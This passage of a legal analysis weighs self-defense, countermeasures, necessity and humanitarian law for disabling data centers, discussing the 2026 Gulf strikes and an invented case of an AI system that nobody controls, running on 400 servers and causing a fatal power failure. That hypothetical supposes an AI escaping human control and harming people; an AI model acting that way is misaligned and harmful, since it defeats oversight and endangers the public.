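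Courts have given little guidance on indirect harm. In 2013, trial judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that the Old Bridge in Mostar was a military objective, but found its destruction disproportionate because it cut residents off from food and medicine. The appeals judges overturned the conviction in 2017, holding that military necessity justified the attack. The trial judgment shows how a court might weigh indirect harm, but the reversal makes it weak authority.

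Critics worry that counting indirect harm asks too much of commanders. An officer deciding whether to bomb a power plant may not know whether the local hospital has generators, or fuel for them. Hathaway and colleagues answer that earlier wars have made the consequences of such attacks easier to predict, and that attackers have a duty to seek the information they can feasibly get. An attacker that never tried to find out who uses a data center should not benefit from its ignorance.

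No interpretation of the rule counts mere inconvenience as civilian harm. The rule lists death, injury and damage, and war disrupts ordinary life so widely that few attacks would be lawful if every delay mattered. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their banking data after the Gulf strikes. The attacker could disregard this loss of access unless it eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

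That leaves the neighboring State in the invented case with little protection, since nobody expects two days of failed card payments to make anyone starve. On the expansive view, the attacker might count the payment company's disabled servers as damaged objects, but it would still not count the canceled purchases. If the outage lasted for weeks in a country where few people carried cash, hunger or missed medicine could become foreseeable, and the attacker would then have to count them.

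### The legality of the 2026 Gulf strikes

The public record does not show whether any armed force was using the Amazon data centers that Iran struck in March 2026. Klonowska and Schmitt, Buzatu, UNIDIR, and Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, all stress this gap. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had much the same news reports to work from and Buzatu relies heavily on Klonowska and Schmitt.

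The indirect evidence on whether American forces used the Gulf sites is mixed. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American military premises, so the sites probably did not store much of it. But armies want AI computing close to where they fight, because distance adds delay. If American forces used these sites at all, they more likely ran AI there than stored files, according to Just Security's analysis.

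Iran's own explanation has damaged its case. Klonowska and Schmitt quote Iranian state television as saying that the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy operations. The law requires an attacker to identify that role before attacking. However, The Intercept describes the purpose as highlighting the centers' role, which would not be an admission of ignorance, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on one translated verb. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also claimed that the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Those uses could make a data center a military objective, but Iran has published no evidence of them.

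Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use. If the sites did have such a use, both writers think outsiders lack the facts to judge proportionality. Buzatu likewise finds that the public record does not show that the strikes were lawful.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on treating the lack of public evidence of military use as a sign that there was none. Armies and cloud companies both have reasons to keep such use secret. A war crime would also depend on what the Iranian commanders knew and intended, which is not public either.

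They also argue that the strikes might have been indiscriminate even if armies were using the sites, because a drone cannot pick out particular servers. They cite a *Tallinn Manual* rule against striking military and civilian servers together when the attacker could have used a more focused cyber operation. That argument depends on evidence that Iran could have carried out such an operation. On the majority view, the whole building is one military objective, so a drone aimed at it is aimed at a lawful target, and the rules on proportionality and precautions govern the harm to other tenants.

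It is unclear whether the drone in the Bahrain strike missed the data center or was aimed at something else. If Iran was attacking another, lawful target, the damage to the data center would be incidental harm.

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran a few days later. SMEX relays reports that one was linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which would make it a more plausible military objective than an ordinary commercial site. Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge these strikes, although they had no more information about military use in the Gulf.

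On March 11, the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of facilities in the region, including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The law still requires a separate assessment of each site.

### Precautions and separate hosting

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to do more than avoid excessive harm. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the harm would be excessive. It must also give an effective warning if circumstances allow. A warning could let a data center's tenants copy their files elsewhere, but it would give the military tenant the same chance, so attackers will often argue that circumstances do not allow one.

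A strike can therefore violate IHL even if the harm is not excessive. On the ICRC's view of dual-use buildings, an attacker would have to disable the army's servers remotely, or hit only the hall that houses them, if this was feasible and achieved the same advantage. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker would not have to use either method to spare the other tenants' machines, but might have to do so to protect the staff.

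Militaries have used reversible methods before. Hathaway and colleagues note that NATO in Serbia and the United States in Iraq used special bombs to disable electrical facilities temporarily, because civilians also needed those facilities. The same reasoning applies to cutting a data center's power when that would be enough.

The State whose army uses the data center must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this. An army can build its own data centers, as South Korea did. It can rent commercial equipment that is separate from civilian systems, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the American military. If it has to share a data center, it can at least avoid those that hold health or banking data.

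Governments resist full separation because commercial clouds give them computing they could not otherwise obtain. Israel, for example, argues that large technology companies offer advanced chips and storage beyond what its own data centers can provide. Moffet and Travers reject this kind of compromise and want physical separation. They compare military use of a shared data center to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. The ICRC asks for physical or technical separation, to the extent feasible.

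Technical separation may let an attacker disable only the army's virtual machines, but it does little to protect other users from a missile. In the majority view, the whole building is a military objective with or without such separation.

The Just Security primer gives the example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel. Only those tanks are military objectives, and the attacker must count any damage to the rest. Similarly, if a cloud company moved its military customers into a separate building, its civilian buildings would not be military objectives, even under the American view, and an attacker would have to count any damage to them. But a power station or cooling plant that served both the military and civilian buildings could still be a military objective, so the company would have to separate those too.

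The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable counterpart to the red cross that would mark the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations. Hickey and colleagues report that engineers announced a prototype deployment in July 2026. The emblem could help a cyber operator avoid a hospital's servers, but it will not protect those servers from a missile aimed at the army's servers in the next rack.

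## One takedown judged under all four tests

The table sets out how each test treats harm to people who had no part in the dispute.

| Test | What the harm is compared with | Whose harm counts | Which kinds count | Whether future danger counts | How strict the limit is | What the acting State still owes third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | The force needed to stop the attack or, for some lawyers, the size of the attack | Everyone's on one view; on another, users matter only in the choice of the least harmful method | No fixed list | Yes, if another attack is imminent or, for some, part of a continuing campaign | No more force than necessary; some also forbid excessive overall harm | Unsettled |
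| Countermeasures | The injury already suffered | The host State's, including its people and companies; other States' losses may count | All kinds, plus the importance of the rights affected | No | "Commensurate" | Everything it owed them before |
| Necessity | A ceiling set by other States' essential interests | That of States owed the obligation, and of the international community; people count through their State | Anything that impairs an essential interest | Yes, if grave and imminent | Must not "seriously impair" | Possibly compensation |
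| IHL | The concrete and direct military advantage | Civilians', whatever their nationality | Death, injury and damage; outages and lost data on some views | Only as military advantage | Not "excessive" | Every duty outside IHL, because IHL excuses nothing |

The terms in the strictness column set different limits. A "commensurate" response must be roughly in line with the injury, while a ban on "excessive" harm gives an attacker far more leeway. In the Lieber Institute essay on proportionality, Schmitt quotes a manual on air and missile warfare that calls an attack excessive when there is "a significant imbalance" between civilian harm and military advantage. Schmitt adds that extensive harm is not always excessive, although an ICRC commentary suggests otherwise. The threshold for a criminal conviction is higher still. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors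 must prove that the harm was "clearly excessive" and that the attacker knew it would be. A State can therefore violate IHL through a strike even if no officer could be convicted for it.

### The three methods in the original case

In the invented case, an AI system that nobody controls runs on 400 of a data center's 20,000 servers. It has caused a power failure in the acting State that killed 4 people and cost $80 million.

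The results depend on facts the case has so far left open. Assume that the host State learned of the system a month before the power failure and refuses to stop it or let anyone else do so. The acting State has good evidence that another failure of about the same size is days away, and no armed conflict exists yet. Assume too that nothing milder than the method being judged would work. A milder method that worked would rule out the harsher one under self-defense and necessity, and probably under countermeasures.

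| Test | Suspend the 400 servers (no deaths, $0.5 million) | Cut the power for 48 hours (2 deaths, $120 million) | Destroy the site (8 deaths, $900 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | Not needed | Fails for most governments | Fails for most governments |
| Countermeasures | Passes | Fails if the deaths make it a use of force; otherwise doubtful | Fails |
| Necessity | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
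| IHL | Does not apply | Forbidden if it starts an armed conflict | Forbidden |

The suspension passes easily. It is very unlikely to count as force, and a loss of $0.5 million is tiny compared with four deaths and $80 million. The acting State can plead either a countermeasure or necessity.

The power cut is harder to judge because two patients are likely to die. If their deaths make it a use of force, it can't be a countermeasure. A government that considers deaths from delayed care too remote to make it a use of force would still have to compare the cut with the original injury. The two are fairly close, since the cut would cause half as many deaths but cost one and a half times as much. Even then, the cut might breach the patients' right to life. Necessity probably fails too, because shutting down 12 hospitals' systems for two days, with fatal results, seriously impairs the host State's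 interest in its people's health. On the balancing view of necessity, the acting State could argue that the cut would prevent four deaths and cause two, but that is a narrow margin when its interest has to outweigh all others.

Proportionality is not the main obstacle to defending the power cut as self-defense. On Schmitt's view, the cut is proportionate because nothing milder would work. O'Meara would also count the harm to patients and the neighboring State's lost card payments, but preventing another failure like the first would probably justify that harm. The cut also matches the attack closely enough to satisfy a tit-for-tat test.

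The harder question is whether the power failure was an armed attack at all. *Contextualizing proportionality* (Cannizzaro, 2006) quotes a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die. So four deaths may not be enough, although a regional power failure affects far more people than a skirmish. The United States would not need the failure to be especially grave, but it would still have to argue that software nobody directs can commit an armed attack, that the host State's refusal permits force on that State's territory, and that remotely cutting the data center's power does not start an armed conflict. If it does start one, IHL forbids the cut because the building is a civilian object.

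IHL also rules out the missile strike, before anyone weighs the eight deaths. Under self-defense, the competing views on proportionality now lead to different results. The strike passes on Schmitt's view if nothing else would work. It fails under tit for tat because it causes twice as many deaths as the power failure and 11 times the cost. It probably fails on O'Meara's view too, unless the next power failure would be much worse than the first.

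Cannizzaro reaches a similar result by asking how much security a State may seek. Writing about Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, Cannizzaro argues that a State must settle for less security if preventing further attacks would cause disproportionate humanitarian harm, even if force is the only way to prevent them. The acting State might therefore have to suspend copies of the system whenever they appear and accept the risk of missing one. Ulbricht, Weiner and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning in *There is Nothing Left*, concluding that Israel violated proportionality by pursuing one of its war aims in Gaza because the means required to achieve it would foreseeably cause excessive damage.

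### If the host State runs the AI system

Suppose the host State's cyber command runs the system and caused the power failure deliberately. The acting State no longer has to argue about whether software can be an attacker, or about host States that are unwilling to act. It still has to show that the failure was grave enough to be an armed attack, and the United States and most other governments disagree about that.

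The results under IHL change more, because the building probably becomes a military objective and the adviser has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Two deaths are unlikely to be excessive if the system is an important weapon. The missile strike, which was plainly unlawful in the original case, is now arguably lawful, at least for a government that rejects tit for tat and has no milder method available. It is harder to defend on the ICRC's view, under which harm to the other tenants' servers also counts.

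The analysis of countermeasures changes less. A deliberate attack is a graver breach than a failure to stop one, so it supports a somewhat larger response, but the response still may not involve force. Schmitt points out that a countermeasure need not affect the agency that committed the wrong. If a foreign navy keeps violating a State's territorial waters, that State may respond against the assets of the foreign interior ministry. So instead of the shared data center, the acting State could disable a government system that is at another site and that no hospital or bank uses.

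The necessity result stays the same, because the ceiling that Arimatsu and Schmitt describe protects a wrongdoer's essential interests too.

### If the host State cannot stop it

If nobody controls the system and the host State has done everything feasible to stop it without success, the host State has committed no wrong. The acting State can therefore no longer justify any method of takedown as a countermeasure.

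The suspension is still lawful, but only under necessity. The acting State must prove a grave and imminent peril and show that it had no lawful alternative, neither of which it had to do for a countermeasure. The obvious alternative is to ask the host State for consent. A host State that can't stop the system has good reason to agree to a harmless suspension. If it refuses, it may no longer be doing everything feasible, and the acting State could then argue that it can take countermeasures after all.

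The power cut is harder to defend than before. Necessity still fails because of the hospitals, and countermeasures are unavailable because the host State is now blameless. Self-defense would require a government to accept force against a State that is merely unable to act, and to treat the software as the attacker. Kreß (2026), in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, finds legal uncertainty about self-defense against non-State actors even in the case of Hamas, an organization with leaders and thousands of fighters. Most governments would therefore have no lawful way to cut the power without consent, even if nothing else would prevent the next failure.

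### If the army rents a tenth of the site

Suppose the host State's army rents 2,000 of the servers to plan operations. The army has nothing to do with the AI system, which still runs on its own 400 servers.

In peacetime this gives the acting State no right to attack the building, so assume that the two States are already at war over something else. The building may then be a military objective. The adviser must compare the civilian harm with the advantage of disabling the army's 2,000 servers. The adviser may not add the benefit of stopping the AI system, because nobody uses that system for military purposes. If the army has good backups, eight deaths could easily be excessive. In the ICRC's view, the adviser would also count the 18,000 servers that the army does not rent.

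The attacker's ignorance about the other tenants also matters here. Schmitt would judge the attack by the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, and cites American and Canadian military manuals for this. Cannizzaro is stricter and argues that an attacker who can't predict the civilian harm with reasonable confidence must not attack. Nobody has a full list of the data center's users, so that rule might prohibit the strike before the adviser counts any of the harm. Schmitt's position is closer to what governments say they do.

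The army's servers don't change the self-defense analysis, because they played no part in the power failure. A strike might therefore satisfy IHL and still be illegal. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, concludes that the two tests apply in parallel and that States must sometimes forgo attacks that IHL would allow.

The army's presence may make the plea of necessity harder to establish. National security is one of the clearest essential interests a State has, so the host State could cite the army's two-day loss of computing as another serious impairment.

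### If the hospitals have working backups

This change affects the power cut more than any other option. Nobody now expects patients to die, so the expected deaths fall from two to none for the power cut and from eight to six for the missile strike. This assumes the cost of each stays the same.

Without the deaths, the power cut is much less likely to be a use of force, although a few governments think severe economic harm might be enough. If it is not force, the acting State can defend it as a countermeasure. It is probably commensurate, because it would cost $120 million and kill nobody, in response to a failure that cost $80 million and killed four people.

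A plea of necessity also becomes possible, because the hospitals no longer suffer a serious impairment. The result may now depend on the neighboring State, which still loses 40 percent of its card payments for two days. The plea could succeed on the narrow reading of Article 25, which excludes that loss because the acting State owes the neighbor no relevant obligation. If the broader reading applies, the plea fails if the neighbor's loss is serious.

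If an armed conflict exists, the power cut now counts as an attack only for governments, such as France, that do not require an attack to have physical effects. Those governments would have to conclude that IHL forbids it, because the building is civilian. The missile strike remains unlawful on every view of IHL.

The hospitals have therefore made it easier for a foreign State to justify cutting their power. The tests are meant to limit harm, and cutting the power would now cause much less of it, though the result seems unfair to the hospitals.

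### If the neighboring State has a treaty right

A treaty right to the payment service gives the neighboring State a new claim against the acting State only if the acting State owes the neighbor an obligation under that treaty. If only the host State promised to keep the service running, the neighbor could complain to the host State, which might answer that the takedown was an outside event it could not resist.

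Suppose instead that all three States have signed a treaty promising not to interrupt one another's payment systems. The suspension is still lawful if the payment company is not among the five tenants it affects. The power cut would now breach the neighbor's rights, even if the hospitals have backups. That the cut is a fully justified countermeasure against the host State would not excuse this breach.

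The acting State would then owe the neighbor reparation. Schmitt says this means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible, paying for the remaining loss and, where appropriate, acknowledging the wrong and apologizing. If the neighboring State bears $30 million of the $120 million loss, that $30 million is a sensible starting figure for compensation.

Necessity could excuse the breach toward the neighbor, which a countermeasure cannot do. But the treaty also makes the neighbor a State "towards which the obligation exists", so its lost card payments count on either reading of Article 25. An acting State with a sound countermeasure against the host may therefore need to plead necessity separately against the neighbor, and that plea may fail.

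Under self-defense, the neighbor can now identify a specific breach, but it is unsettled whether self-defense excuses it. The treaty makes no difference under international humanitarian law, which protects the neighbor's civilians the same way as any other civilians.

### Errors in moving between the tests

Under Article 51 of the ILC Articles, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury already suffered, so an adviser cannot count forecast harm. Suppose intelligence officers expect the next power failure to kill 40 people and cost $2 billion. If the adviser treated this forecast as the injury, a $120 million power cut would be only 6 percent of it. Compared with the $80 million already lost, the power cut is 150 percent. The forecast is still relevant to self-defense and necessity.

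A similar mistake is possible within self-defense. Several small attacks may together amount to an armed attack, but Cannizzaro doubts that the defender may then scale its response to their combined size. In July 2006, many governments accepted that Israel was defending itself, apparently because Hezbollah had attacked it repeatedly, but judged its response disproportionate to the particular incidents that had prompted it. This is an inference from what governments said about one war, and Lubell and Cohen are more willing to let a defender act against a campaign that is set to continue. Still, an adviser who adds up ten small power failures to establish an armed attack should not assume that the total also sets the permitted response.

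**An outage that IHL may not count can still matter under the other tests.** Take again the three-week outage that kills nobody and costs $1 billion. On the restrictive view of IHL, none of this counts as civilian harm. If the adviser therefore deletes it from the inventory, the takedown will wrongly look harmless under the other tests too. The outage costs 12.5 times the original injury, so the takedown would very likely fail as a countermeasure. According to the commentary that the United Nations reprinted, a clearly disproportionate response may also suggest that the State meant to punish. Three weeks without card payments could defeat a plea of necessity as well. Even within IHL, Schmitt sees a growing trend toward treating lost functionality as damage.

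Outages are also easy to overlook because they leave little visible damage. Ulbricht and colleagues used satellite radar images to measure the destruction in Gaza. This method can detect damage to buildings, but not the loss of a clinic's appointment system.

A lawful result under one test does not answer another. Lieber Institute's *Exceptions to the Separation Between the Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello* (2025) states the usual rule that the law on resorting to force and the law on conducting hostilities apply separately, so a good reason to fight does not relax humanitarian law. In 2007, trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone gave two convicted men shorter sentences because their forces had fought for a cause that was "palpably just and defendable". The appeals judges reversed this in 2008, holding that political motives must not affect how a court applies humanitarian law.

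A government that feared being destroyed by an AI system would probably cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defense, with a State's survival at stake. That could suggest that IHL permits more when the danger is great enough. Van den Boogaard quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who warns that accepting this would "mean the end of IHL as we know it", and Christopher Greenwood, who thinks the Court meant only that a State must satisfy both IHL and the law of self-defense. Greenwood's reading is the better one for an adviser to follow. The judges split seven to seven on the passage, and the President's casting vote decided it.

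An attack that violates IHL may also fail the test for self-defense, although complying with IHL does not make an attack lawful self-defense. According to the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting*, attacking something that is not a military objective can also violate the necessity and proportionality conditions of self-defense. The article cites the nuclear weapons opinion and the European Union's 2009 inquiry into the war in Georgia in support. Yoram Dinstein disagrees and holds that a breach of IHL does not affect the conditions of self-defense at all. If the missile strike's breach of IHL in the original case also violates those conditions, the acting State loses its claim of self-defense. The host State can then say that it is the victim of an unlawful use of force and may even claim a right to respond with force.

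**Adding deaths and money together.** Putting a price on each life would turn the comparison for a countermeasure into simple arithmetic. But the answer would then depend on the price:

| Value placed on one life | Original power failure | 48-hour power cut |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| $20 million | $160 million | $160 million |
| $50 million | $280 million | $220 million |

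The adviser could make the response look larger or smaller than the injury by choosing a different row, and Article 51 has no rule for which row to use. A single total also hides the two deaths, which may decide whether the power cut is a use of force. Even where deaths are the only harm, IHL does not judge an attack by subtracting one death toll from the other. As Schmitt points out, an attack that kills six enemy fighters and seven civilians is not unlawful just because more civilians died than fighters.

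### Whether one principle underlies the tests

Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, thought that proportionality ran through much of this law. In *On Proportionality of Countermeasures in International Law*, Franck (2008) argues that the principle governs how far a State may answer a provocation with an otherwise illegal act. He finds it in armed conflicts, trade disputes and restrictions on human rights, and thinks frequent use has made it much less vague. In *Proportionality in International Law*, Franck (2011) gives much of the credit to "second opinions", the rulings of courts and other institutions that review a State's response afterwards, because each careful ruling makes the next case easier to decide.

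That is a fair description of trade disputes, where tribunals rule regularly. It is less convincing for takedowns, because none of the courts and tribunals behind the four tests has ever judged one. Franck admits that some of the case law has been "disappointingly episodic" and quotes a skeptic, the lawyer David Kennedy, who calls weighing a metaphor. Kennedy reports that military professionals give no clear answer when asked how many civilians they may kill to spare one of their own soldiers a given risk.

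Franck's principle also fits only two of the four tests well if proportionality is about answering provocations. Self-defense and countermeasures respond to something another State or group has done, but a State can plead necessity against a State that did nothing, and IHL applies in the same way to both sides, whoever provoked the war.

Cannizzaro finds that the self-defense and IHL tests are structured differently. The law of self-defense puts the attacked State's interest in stopping the attack first, and other interests only limit how the State may do so. IHL gives neither side's interests priority, so it has to balance military advantage against civilian harm in each attack. But Cannizzaro treats the IHL test as part of the self-defense test where following the self-defense test alone would defeat the purposes of IHL.

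Eliav Lieblich (2020) argues in *On the continuous and concurrent application of Ad Bellum and In Bello* that the limits in self-defense law and IHL both apply throughout a war. He finds that they share some moral and conceptual features but thinks lawyers should not merge them. The contents list of the same volume, *Lieber Studies Volume 5*, edited by Claus Kreß and Robert Lawless, includes a chapter by Geoffrey Corn on the "essential link" between necessity and proportionality in self-defense. Newton and May (2014) devote one chapter of their book on proportionality to its "multiplicity of meanings" and another to the "uniqueness" of the version in IHL.

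Some philosophers would connect the tests more closely than lawyers do. Thomas Hurka, whom van den Boogaard quotes, thinks a tactic can justifiably cause more civilian harm when the war will do more good, so harm that was acceptable in fighting Nazi Germany would not have been acceptable in the Falklands War. On this reasoning, an attacker could kill more bystanders to stop an AI system threatening millions of people than to stop one threatening a single city. IHL does not allow this because every army believes its own cause is important, though many people would find the reasoning intuitive.

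*Mara'abe*, a decision of Israel's Supreme Court, provides a more useful way to compare the tests. The court, reviewing Israel's conduct as an occupying power, divided proportionality into three questions: whether the measure serves its goal, whether it is the least harmful measure that would do so, and whether the harm is in proportion to the benefit.

Schmitt's version of self-defense tests only the takedown's goal and whether a less harmful method would achieve it, while O'Meara's also requires the benefit to justify the harm. The countermeasures test compares the harm with the injury already suffered rather than with the benefit. Necessity requires the least harmful method and also limits the harm, and on the stricter view no benefit can justify exceeding that limit. IHL requires the benefit to justify the harm but counts only military benefits, and its rules on precautions cover the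 choice of less harmful methods.

The tests therefore overlap considerably, but not enough to predict the result of one from another. If the hospitals have working backups, the same $120 million power cut is probably a lawful countermeasure when the host State refused to act. When the host State did its best and failed, the cut may be unlawful because it affects card payments in a third country.
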